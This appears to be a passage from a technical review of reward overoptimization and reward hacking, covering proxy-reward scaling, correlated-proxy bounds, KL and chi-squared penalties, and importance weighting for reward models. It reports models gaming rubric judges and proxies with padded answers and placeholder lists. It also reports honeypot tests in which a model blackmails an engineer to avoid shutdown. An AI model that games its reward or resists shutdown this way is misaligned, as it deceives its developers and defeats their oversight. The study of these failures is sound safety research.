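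Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and the reward is implicit in how far the policy has raised or lowered each response's probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint on divergence, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

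The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller policies overoptimized more. The two results may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model.

### Hacking while the correlation stays positive

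Agents can hack a proxy even when it is not obviously bad. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of the neural network. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five cases it fell suddenly.

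In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. Tests on the small networks would not have revealed this failure.

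Pan and colleagues then measured the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent, once at an early checkpoint, less than 1% of the way through training, and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower at the trained checkpoint but still high, and hacking occurred anyway. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed on the merging road had a negative correlation.

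The early result shows why a good correlation before training is not enough. The later result complicates the case for post-optimization testing, because the correlation often looked good on the optimized policy's own behaviour too. This is probably because a correlation within one policy's runs ignores differences between policies. Suppose the early agent averages 10 on both rewards, and the trained agent averages 20 on the proxy and 5 on the true reward. In each agent's runs, a better-than-usual proxy reward may still go with a better-than-usual true reward. The fall from 10 to 5 appears only in a comparison of the average true reward before and after training. A post-optimization test should therefore measure the level of the objective as well as its correlation with the proxy.

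The correlation was somewhat informative. The most highly correlated proxies in the study led to no hacking, and the negatively correlated proxy led to some of the worst hacking.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons, a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move up to a KL divergence of K from the starting policy. They prove that

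gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K and M each limit how well a policy can do. If K is small, the policy cannot concentrate on the best responses, even if the comparisons have identified them. If M is small, there are too few comparisons to identify them. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n. Extra divergence beyond about log(pM) therefore cannot raise the ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

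To test the rule, the researchers trained ten reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model could reach. For the smallest reward models, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M 99.0%, a curve in √M 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%. The results clearly support very slow growth, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the two larger sizes of reward model, the tests with noiseless labels did favour √(log M).

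Under this rule, supporting more optimization takes much more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the rule may not hold for extra comparisons on the same prompts. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with a policy that they train. The theorem also covers only how high the gold reward can go, not how far it will fall if a developer continues past the peak.

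### The same pattern in recent training runs

A similar rise and fall occurs when a language model grades responses against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 prompts from a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score served as the gold reward.

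The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges' scores widened from 29 points to 44. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240, although it was earning about 98% of the available reward on the training questions. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

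A constant difference in strictness between the judges could explain a gap between their scores, but not a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises. The gold judge's errors might have changed as the policy changed, so Yang, Guo and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions they all ran to the maximum length. This supports the view that the policy had learned superficial ways to satisfy generic criteria such as "well-organized".

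As a remedy, the researchers left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut would always be rewarded. Peak gold scores hardly changed, but they declined less afterward. With half the criteria left out, the gold score on science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all criteria were kept.

Two other reports describe similar failures with different rewards. *Better Call Reward*, a 2026 paper on legal reasoning models, reports that accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, the model was writing longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that was rewarded for searching often, citing sources and following a format. Its reward held at about 0.50 while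 its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

In all these cases, an independent measurement during training exposed the problem. The evidence for post-optimization testing is therefore strong for cases where developers optimize heavily against a fixed proxy. It does not show that overoptimization is inevitable at the amount of optimization developers normally use, since researchers often continue training after the independent measurement peaks to study the decline.

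### When an evaluation becomes a training target

Behavioural evaluations can lose their value in a similar way. In 2025, Anthropic described fictional scenarios, or honeypots, in which a model could achieve a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this misbehaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, partly by training it on new scenarios similar to those in the evaluation.

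Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot evaluations only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also included careful reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

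The researchers then tried a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this data improved honeypot scores as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots did, and the model also did better in the audits. A good honeypot score was better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere after training on advice than after training on honeypots, because the advice data did not resemble the test.

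Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on scenarios like those in the evaluation is risky, because it can hide misalignment without removing much of it. They still think it is sensible for fixing a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. The audits cover a finite set of situations, so they too could become less informative if developers chose training methods by their audit scores.

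The honeypot evaluation was run on the trained model, so it sampled outputs from the post-optimization distribution. Its weak point was that the prompts came from the same narrow family as the training scenarios. A developer who tests after optimization should also include some prompts unlike anything that guided the training.

### The gap an optimizer reaches

There is no single post-optimization distribution, because different optimization methods find different errors in the proxy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse: the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any policy in a given set, the amount by which it overrates the policy that an optimizer actually finds, and the largest fall in the true reward during optimization. Broad and worst-case tests mostly concern the first, whereas a post-optimization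 test measures the second.

Wahi illustrates the difference with five possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The largest possible gap is 0.9 for both proxies. It occurs under proxy A when the policy always produces e, and under proxy B when the policy always produces a.

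With proxy A, best-of-n first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68. The true reward then falls toward 0.10 as best-of-n settles on e, where the gap is as large as possible. An optimizer that can move freely but is penalized for KL divergence ends at a true reward of 0.40 and a gap of about 0.53 under the weakest penalty Wahi tried. A third optimizer, which can only shift probability along one fixed direction up to a set limit, ends at a true reward of 0.60 and a gap of 0.19. The gap varies almost fivefold across the three optimizers, with the same proxy and starting policy.

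Proxy B's main error, however, is on the most common output, and the restricted optimizer moves towards it, ending at a true reward of 0.04. Limits on an optimizer protect against errors it can't reach, but not against errors close to the starting policy. A test on the starting policy would easily find proxy B's error, which appears in half of all outputs, but could miss proxy A's error on e.

Mathematical bounds on the loss often depend on how far a policy has moved, but Wahi gives another example in which the proxy's overestimate is smaller for the policy that moved farther. Both examples are calculations with made-up rewards, so they prove that such differences are possible but don't show how large they are for real language models.

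If a developer changes the optimizer, the amount of training or the size of the policy, an earlier post-optimization test may no longer apply. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found make it risky to extrapolate from a smaller run. Fixing the proxy also changes the distribution, because the old exploit will bring less reward and the next policy may learn a different one.

### The cost of testing after training

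A post-optimization test requires measuring the objective repeatedly, the expense a proxy is meant to avoid. In the medical experiment, the gold judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training response.

Besides detecting the problem, repeated measurement lets a developer stop when the gold score peaks, and collecting new labels from the updated policy can help train a better reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of splitting a movement of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single round, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds βd log 2. They did not test this estimate, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

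A less demanding approach is to predict what optimization will amplify. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, did this for robots that learn from a reward model's scores of camera images. In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer, and a common failure was to open the upper drawer instead. On the starting policy's attempts, the reward model barely distinguished successes from these wrong-drawer failures, giving a random success the higher score only 54% of the time. When all failures were included, the figure was 85%, which made the model look reliable, but most of the other failures were attempts that made little progress and were easy to recognize.

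Training against this reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. A developer who tested the trained policy only for success would have approved it. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

The best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ produces an attempt τ with probability proportional to π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the proxy reward. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its average proxy reward is above the average for all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so optimization made them more common even though successes averaged slightly higher, at 0.64.

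Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs only the starting policy. They label a sample of its attempts by outcome, score them with the reward model and compare the average scores for each outcome. The check was right in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, it identified the one in which training would make the robot stack the wrong block more often. The rate of wrong stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

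This answers part of the objection that nobody can sample the optimized policy before it exists, but the developers must already know which kind of failure to label, and the starting policy must produce it often enough to measure. In these studies, the failure occurred in 14% to 20% of attempts. If it occurred in only 0.1%, a sample of 512 attempts would have a 40% chance of containing at least one. Luo and colleagues also note that full training can create new behaviour, which their formula describes only approximately. For example, if a starting policy never stops its car on the ramp, no sample of its driving will contain that outcome for the reward model to score.

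## How far agreement under the starting policy carries

Developers can most easily compare a proxy with the intended objective on samples from the starting policy, because these are available before training begins. A theorem shows that agreement under the starting policy gives some guarantee of a good result after optimization, but the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from its starting point. If it did not weaken, much of the expensive testing of trained policies would be unnecessary.

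### Hacking as a loss relative to the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue that designers usually imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the objective within it. They therefore call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a positive Pearson correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the starting policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

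Their main example is the traffic simulation in which Pan and colleagues' agents raised the average speed by blocking the ramp. When people drive, high average speeds go with short commutes, so average speed is a correlated proxy for commute time. But human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data from ordinary driving contain almost no sign of the problem.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Because of the threshold, a mediocre result does not count as hacking. This makes the definition narrower than overoptimization, since a gold reward that has fallen from its peak may still be above its starting level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts this definition as a less strict alternative to Skalse and colleagues' condition.

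Reward models trained on the starting policy's responses should usually qualify as correlated proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the starting policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

### What the correlation guarantees

Suppose we measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations of each reward under the starting policy. Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* then states that

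true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The developer can observe the proxy gain. 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that a linear relationship with the true reward does not explain. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy, calculated over the states and actions they visit. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward or the optimized policy has moved further from the starting policy. The theorem also requires that the optimized policy do only things the starting policy has some chance of doing.

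To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one distribution to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder therefore accounts for at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest is r times the true gain.

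A worse proxy does not give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.50√χ² when r is 0.8 and 0.21√χ² when r is 0.4.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

For best-of-n, we can calculate the chi-squared divergence exactly. Take one prompt and assume that the proxy scores are continuous, so there are no ties. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. If we draw a response from the starting policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given value of u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence is the average of the squared ratio under the starting policy, minus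 1:

χ² = ∫₀¹ (nuⁿ⁻¹)² du − 1 = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives the same formula and shows that it is an upper bound when responses can tie. With ties, using the formula in the theorem can therefore only understate the guaranteed gain.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Then √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the proxy gain is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.77 at n = 16. The guaranteed gain at n = 16 is therefore (1.77 − 0.6 × 2.69)/0.8 = 0.19 standard deviations.

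| n | Proxy gain | χ² | Lower bound on true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | −1.26 | 1.87 |

The negative bound at n = 64 means only that the correlation no longer guarantees an improvement, not that the true reward will fall. If the two rewards are jointly normal, as in the last column, the true gain is r times the proxy gain and keeps growing. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are environments in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not positive for any policy.

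With normal scores, the guaranteed gain eventually turns negative for any imperfect proxy. For large n, χ² is about n/2, so the penalty grows with the square root of n, while the proxy gain grows only with the square root of log n. Mroueh proves that if the proxy's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the proxy gain is at most √(2 × KL divergence) standard deviations, so no policy can beat this kind of growth. In the example, the bound turns negative at n = 22. With a correlation of 0.95 it would do so at about n = 140, and with 0.99 at about n = 1,000.

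Pooling many prompts can weaken the guarantee further. Best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, but part of the variance in pooled scores may come from differences between prompts. If half of the proxy's variance comes from these differences, the proxy gain in pooled standard deviations falls by about 29%. With the same pooled correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed gain is then 0.06 at n = 4, and no gain is guaranteed at n = 16.

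Agreement would hold up better under optimization if the proxy were within some error ε of the gold reward on every response, a case Mroueh considers. The disagreement could then reduce the gain from best-of-n by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the best-of-n and starting policies, which never exceeds 1. If ε is half a standard deviation and both rewards use the same scale, best-of-64 is sure to gain at least 1.42 standard deviations. But a sample from the starting policy cannot show that the error is small on every response, including the rare ones that optimization favours.

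### Penalizing distance with chi-squared instead of KL

The theorem suggests a way to train. Instead of maximizing the proxy alone, a developer can maximize

proxy return − λ√χ²,

where λ is the proxy's standard deviation under the starting policy times √(1 − r²). A less accurate proxy calls for a stronger penalty.

Developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence, which increases less than χ² when a policy makes rare responses much more likely. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 was an exploit, and a policy that moved 70% of its probability onto exploits had a KL divergence of 4.2 nats. Best-of-180 has the same KL divergence if there are no ties. But χ² is about 489 for the exploiting policy and 89 for best-of-180, because the exploiting policy multiplies the probability of a few responses by 700.

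Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five environments. The first was the traffic simulation. In the second, a pandemic simulation, the agent set lockdown levels, and the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. In the third, the agent dosed insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The fifth was a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

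The proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy in all five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
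| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

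Training without a penalty led to hacking every time, so a positive correlation under the starting policy does not by itself prevent hacking. A penalty on visited states and actions improved results in all four environments where the researchers tried it.

The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less. Chi-squared did better in each environment when the penalty covered both states and actions, but the margin was small except in the tomato task. When the penalty covered only the states visited, KL gave the best penalized result in the pandemic task (−10.24, versus −10.68 for chi-squared).

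Chi-squared had a clearer advantage in needing less careful tuning. For the chatbot, it improved on the starting policy at five penalty strengths spanning a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two, about threefold apart. At its best setting, KL also led to hacking in one of the five runs, and GPT-4o mini preferred that run's answers to the starting policy's only 12% of the time. The median win rates were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL.

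These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer would not have. In the traffic task, reducing the best chi-squared penalty to a quarter of its strength lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35. Too strong a penalty can also lower the true reward, as in the glucose task, where the strongest setting tried gave −113, well below the starting policy's −72.6. An exact solution to the penalized problem could not have done worse than the starting policy at that strength, so the approximations used in training must have caused the shortfall.

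### Small changes in action that add up

In the glucose task, penalizing changes in the agent's actions avoided most of the loss from unpenalized training but did not improve on the starting policy. Penalizing changes in the states the agent visited improved on the starting policy a great deal. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the starting policy, but the effect accumulates until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in visited states measures this drift directly.

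Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple case to prove that no penalty on how far a new policy's actions diverge from the starting policy's, whether based on KL, chi-squared or a similar divergence, can guarantee that a higher penalized score means a higher true reward. An agent in a good state can stay there or move to a bad state that it can never leave, and the proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward. If the starting policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step, the new policy leaves with probability 2%, and the discount factor is 0.99, then the KL divergence between their actions is only about 0.004 nats per step. Yet the share of discounted time that the agent spends in the bad state rises from 50% to 67%.

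The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt with one response, so the table has no separate chatbot results. They differ for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, such as one that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

Penalizing visited states is harder to implement because nobody can calculate how often a policy reaches each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a discriminator network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies.

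### Preparing for the worst true reward

Theorem 5.1 gives a valid lower bound on the true gain, but not the highest one possible. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng assume only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy under the starting policy, and calculate the worst result that any such reward allows. In standard deviations, it is

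r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The last term is smaller than in Theorem 5.1 because part of the policy's movement is only towards higher proxy scores, and the correlation already determines how that part affects the true reward. In the best-of-n example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.44 to 0.54 at n = 4, but stays at 0.19 at n = 16. At n = 64 it is −1.17. Both formulas reach zero when the proxy gain equals √((1 − r²) χ²), so the exact formula changes only the size of the guarantee.

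The formula also gives the true reward on which best-of-64 would do worst. This reward rises with the proxy score until about the 94th percentile and then falls steeply. A response at the 94th percentile would be 1.6 standard deviations better than average, and one at the 99th would be 1.4 standard deviations worse than average. The overall correlation would still be 0.8, because so few of the starting policy's responses are in the range where the two rewards disagree.

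Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize this worst case in the same five environments and compared them with their own runs of Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Every policy they reported had a negative worst-case return, even when the actual true reward rose. In the traffic task, their policy improved the true reward by 12.7 standard deviations, but its worst case under the assumed correlation of 0.3 was a loss of 268. Laidlaw and colleagues' method improved the true reward more, by 16.9, but its worst case was a loss of about 19,600.

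The new method was therefore more robust in the worst case but not consistently better in practice. It earned a higher true reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the pandemic and glucose tasks, and a lower one on the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks. A developer who considers the worst case implausible might reasonably prefer the older method.

Knowing the structure of the true reward can make the worst case less extreme, but only if the list of features is right. Liu and colleagues also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. A policy trained on this assumption had a worst-case gain of 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the features were those in the proxy, which for traffic included speed instead of commute time. When the researchers used the features of the true reward, the worst-case gains became losses of 0.12 and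 0.17.

### Measuring the correlation

Both methods need a value for r, and neither team had a principled way to choose it. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. The choice made a large difference. In the traffic task, their method improved the true reward from the starting policy's −1,004 to −750 with r set to 0.3 and −733 with 0.4, but the other seven values they tried all did worse than the starting policy. With r set to 0.1, the true reward was −1,428, even though assuming a low correlation should in theory be safe because it keeps the policy close to where it started.

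Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the starting policy's behaviour. This requires only one set of labels, which is less than testing throughout training would need, but the labels have to reflect the intended objective. Suppose 100 labelled responses give a correlation of 0.8. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86, and at the lower end best-of-16 has no guaranteed gain. With 1,000 labels, the interval is 0.78 to 0.82, and the guaranteed gain at the lower end is 0.09 standard deviations.

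Rare exploits can make the estimate much too high. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution on ordinary responses and the proxy equals it, but one response in 1,000 is an exploit with a quality of −5 and a proxy score of 5. The true correlation is 0.95. A sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no exploits, and the measured correlation would then be exactly 1. The theorem would appear to guarantee that the true reward rises in step with the proxy for any n, but best-of-1,000 would return an exploit 63% of the time. With the correct correlation, the theorem gives no guarantee at n = 1,000, but a developer who could reliably measure the effect of such exploits would already have found some.

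### Behaviour the starting policy never shows

If the starting policy never takes some action in some state, its data place no limit on how bad that action could be. Liu and colleagues' worst case is then unlimited, so they left the affected runs out of their worst-case figures and reported separately how often policies took such actions. In the traffic task, the policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method spent about 0.04% of its time in states and actions absent from the starting policy's data. Training the discriminator more thoroughly halved this figure, and Liu and colleagues' method reduced it to zero. They detected no unfamiliar behaviour in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed rare cases.

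A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so it technically meets the theorem's condition, but this makes little difference in practice. If training raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to 1%, that response alone adds about 0.01²/10⁻⁹ = 100,000 to χ². With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem's penalty is then about 190 standard deviations, far more than any realistic proxy gain.

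Staying close to the starting policy also rules out improvements that depend on unfamiliar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if the only way to improve is to do something the starting policy never does, the theorem cannot guarantee any gain. Their method works best when the starting policy is already good. The best penalized policy achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, and about 21% in the pandemic task.

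## Where to collect preference data, and whether reweighting can replace it

To improve a policy well beyond its starting point, a developer needs a proxy that is accurate on responses the starting policy rarely writes. The developer can get one by paying annotators to compare the new policy's responses. A cheaper option, if it works, is to reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those whose responses the new policy is likely to write.

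### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer has labelled cases from a distribution p, but wants the average of some quantity ℓ(x), such as the reward model's error on case x, under another distribution q. Importance weighting multiplies each case's contribution by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

A case three times as common under q as under p gets weight w(x) = 3. The weighted average of ℓ under p equals its ordinary average under q, since Σ p(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = Σ q(x) ℓ(x).

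This holds only under covariate shift, and only if p gives some probability to every case that can occur under q. If the new policy writes a kind of response that the starting policy never wrote, the sample contains no such response to upweight.

Developers can use the same weights to train a model, by multiplying its error on each training case by w(x). Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, with a large sample, these weights are best if the model cannot represent the true relationship. Otherwise, equal weights are best.

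For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only inputs between 1 and 2 matter in use. The weights are 2 for the upper half of the range and 0 for the lower half. Without weights, the best straight line is y = 2x − 2/3, which has a mean squared error of 0.089 on the upper half. With weights, it is y = 3x − 13/6, which has an error 16 times smaller. A model with an x² term can fit the whole range without weights, so weighting only discards half of the data.

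*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves, for a large class of problems, that no method has a better error rate than ordinary unweighted fitting if the model can represent the truth. In that case, weighted fitting needs more data to do as well.

The implications for a reward model with a billion parameters are less clear. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that even very flexible models need importance weights if they cannot represent the true function. But a larger model can represent more functions, so it needs the weights less. The paper also describes an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which importance weights affected a neural network classifier only early in training, and made little difference once the network had separated the classes.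 Reweighting may therefore have little effect on a large reward model.

Testing differs from training because even a very flexible reward model will usually have different average accuracy under p and under q if it is more accurate on some cases than on others. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a weighted form of cross-validation because the ordinary form gives biased results when inputs shift.

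### How much a reweighted sample is worth

Weighting reduces precision, because a few cases with large weights can dominate the average. The effective sample size is the number of fresh cases from q that would give about the same precision as n weighted cases from p:

effective sample size = n / (1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of q from p, and 1 + χ² is the average squared weight. The formula assumes that the quantity being averaged varies about as much among heavily weighted cases as among the rest. In the example with the straight line, the average squared weight is 2, so n cases count as n/2, as one would expect when half of them have a weight of zero.

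Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled responses from the starting policy and wants to reweight them to judge the output of best-of-64. By the formula for best-of-n in the previous section, the average squared weight is 64²/127 = 32.3, so the 1,000 responses are worth about as much as 31 labelled best-of-64 responses. If 80% of the best-of-64 responses are acceptable, the standard error of the estimate is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 fresh labels on best-of-64 responses. The error is larger because the roughly 16 responses with the highest proxy scores carry about 63% of the weight.

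Reweighting is less reliable for comparisons than for single responses, because both responses have to be typical of the new policy. If the two responses are independent, the average squared weight of a pair is the square of the average squared weight of a single response.

| Optimized policy | Average squared weight of one response | 1,000 responses count as | 1,000 comparisons count as |
|---|---|---|---|
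| Best-of-4 | 2.3 | 438 | 191 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.3 | 121 | 15 |
| Best-of-64 | 32.3 | 31 | 1 |

Reweighting 1,000 old labels to judge best-of-64 therefore saves the developer only about 31 new ones. To produce 31 best-of-64 responses for labeling, the developer would have to draw about 2,000 from the starting policy, but drawing responses is usually much cheaper than having people judge them.

An effective sample size calculated from the data can also be far too high. In the earlier example, where optimization raised the share of exploits from 0.1% to 70%, each exploit should have a weight of 700 and every other response a weight of 0.3, so the effective sample size of 1,000 responses is about two. But there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 responses contain no exploits. All the weights would then be equal, and the developer would calculate an effective sample size of 1,000. The only sign of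 a problem would be that the weights average 0.3 when they should average about 1.

A common compromise, which Shimodaira also proposed, is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the full correction and a power of 0 gives equal weights. Flattening makes the estimate more stable, but the result no longer describes q.

### Retraining a reward model on old comparisons

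A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses can't be expected to be accurate on other responses. As the policy changes, the reward model must increasingly extrapolate to score its responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimization as this kind of covariate shift. They assume that no reward model of the chosen type can match human preferences everywhere. Under this assumption, even with unlimited comparisons, standard training finds the best approximation for the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for the current policy's.

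Their method begins with an ordinary reward model and trains a policy against it on 100,000 generated responses. It then assigns each of the original comparisons the weight

w = [π(y₁) π(y₂)] / [π₀(y₁) π₀(y₂)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. A language model gives every response a probability that the developer can calculate, so the ratio is known exactly. The researchers train a second reward model on the same comparisons with these weights, and then continue training the policy against it. They also measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate near the current one. They usually do this once or twice, without any new labels.

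Their theorem shows why the full weights are hard to use. The bound on the reward model's excess error is proportional to the largest weight and typically falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight doubles, it takes four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound. Weights for text can be very large. If each token of a 100-token response becomes 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000.

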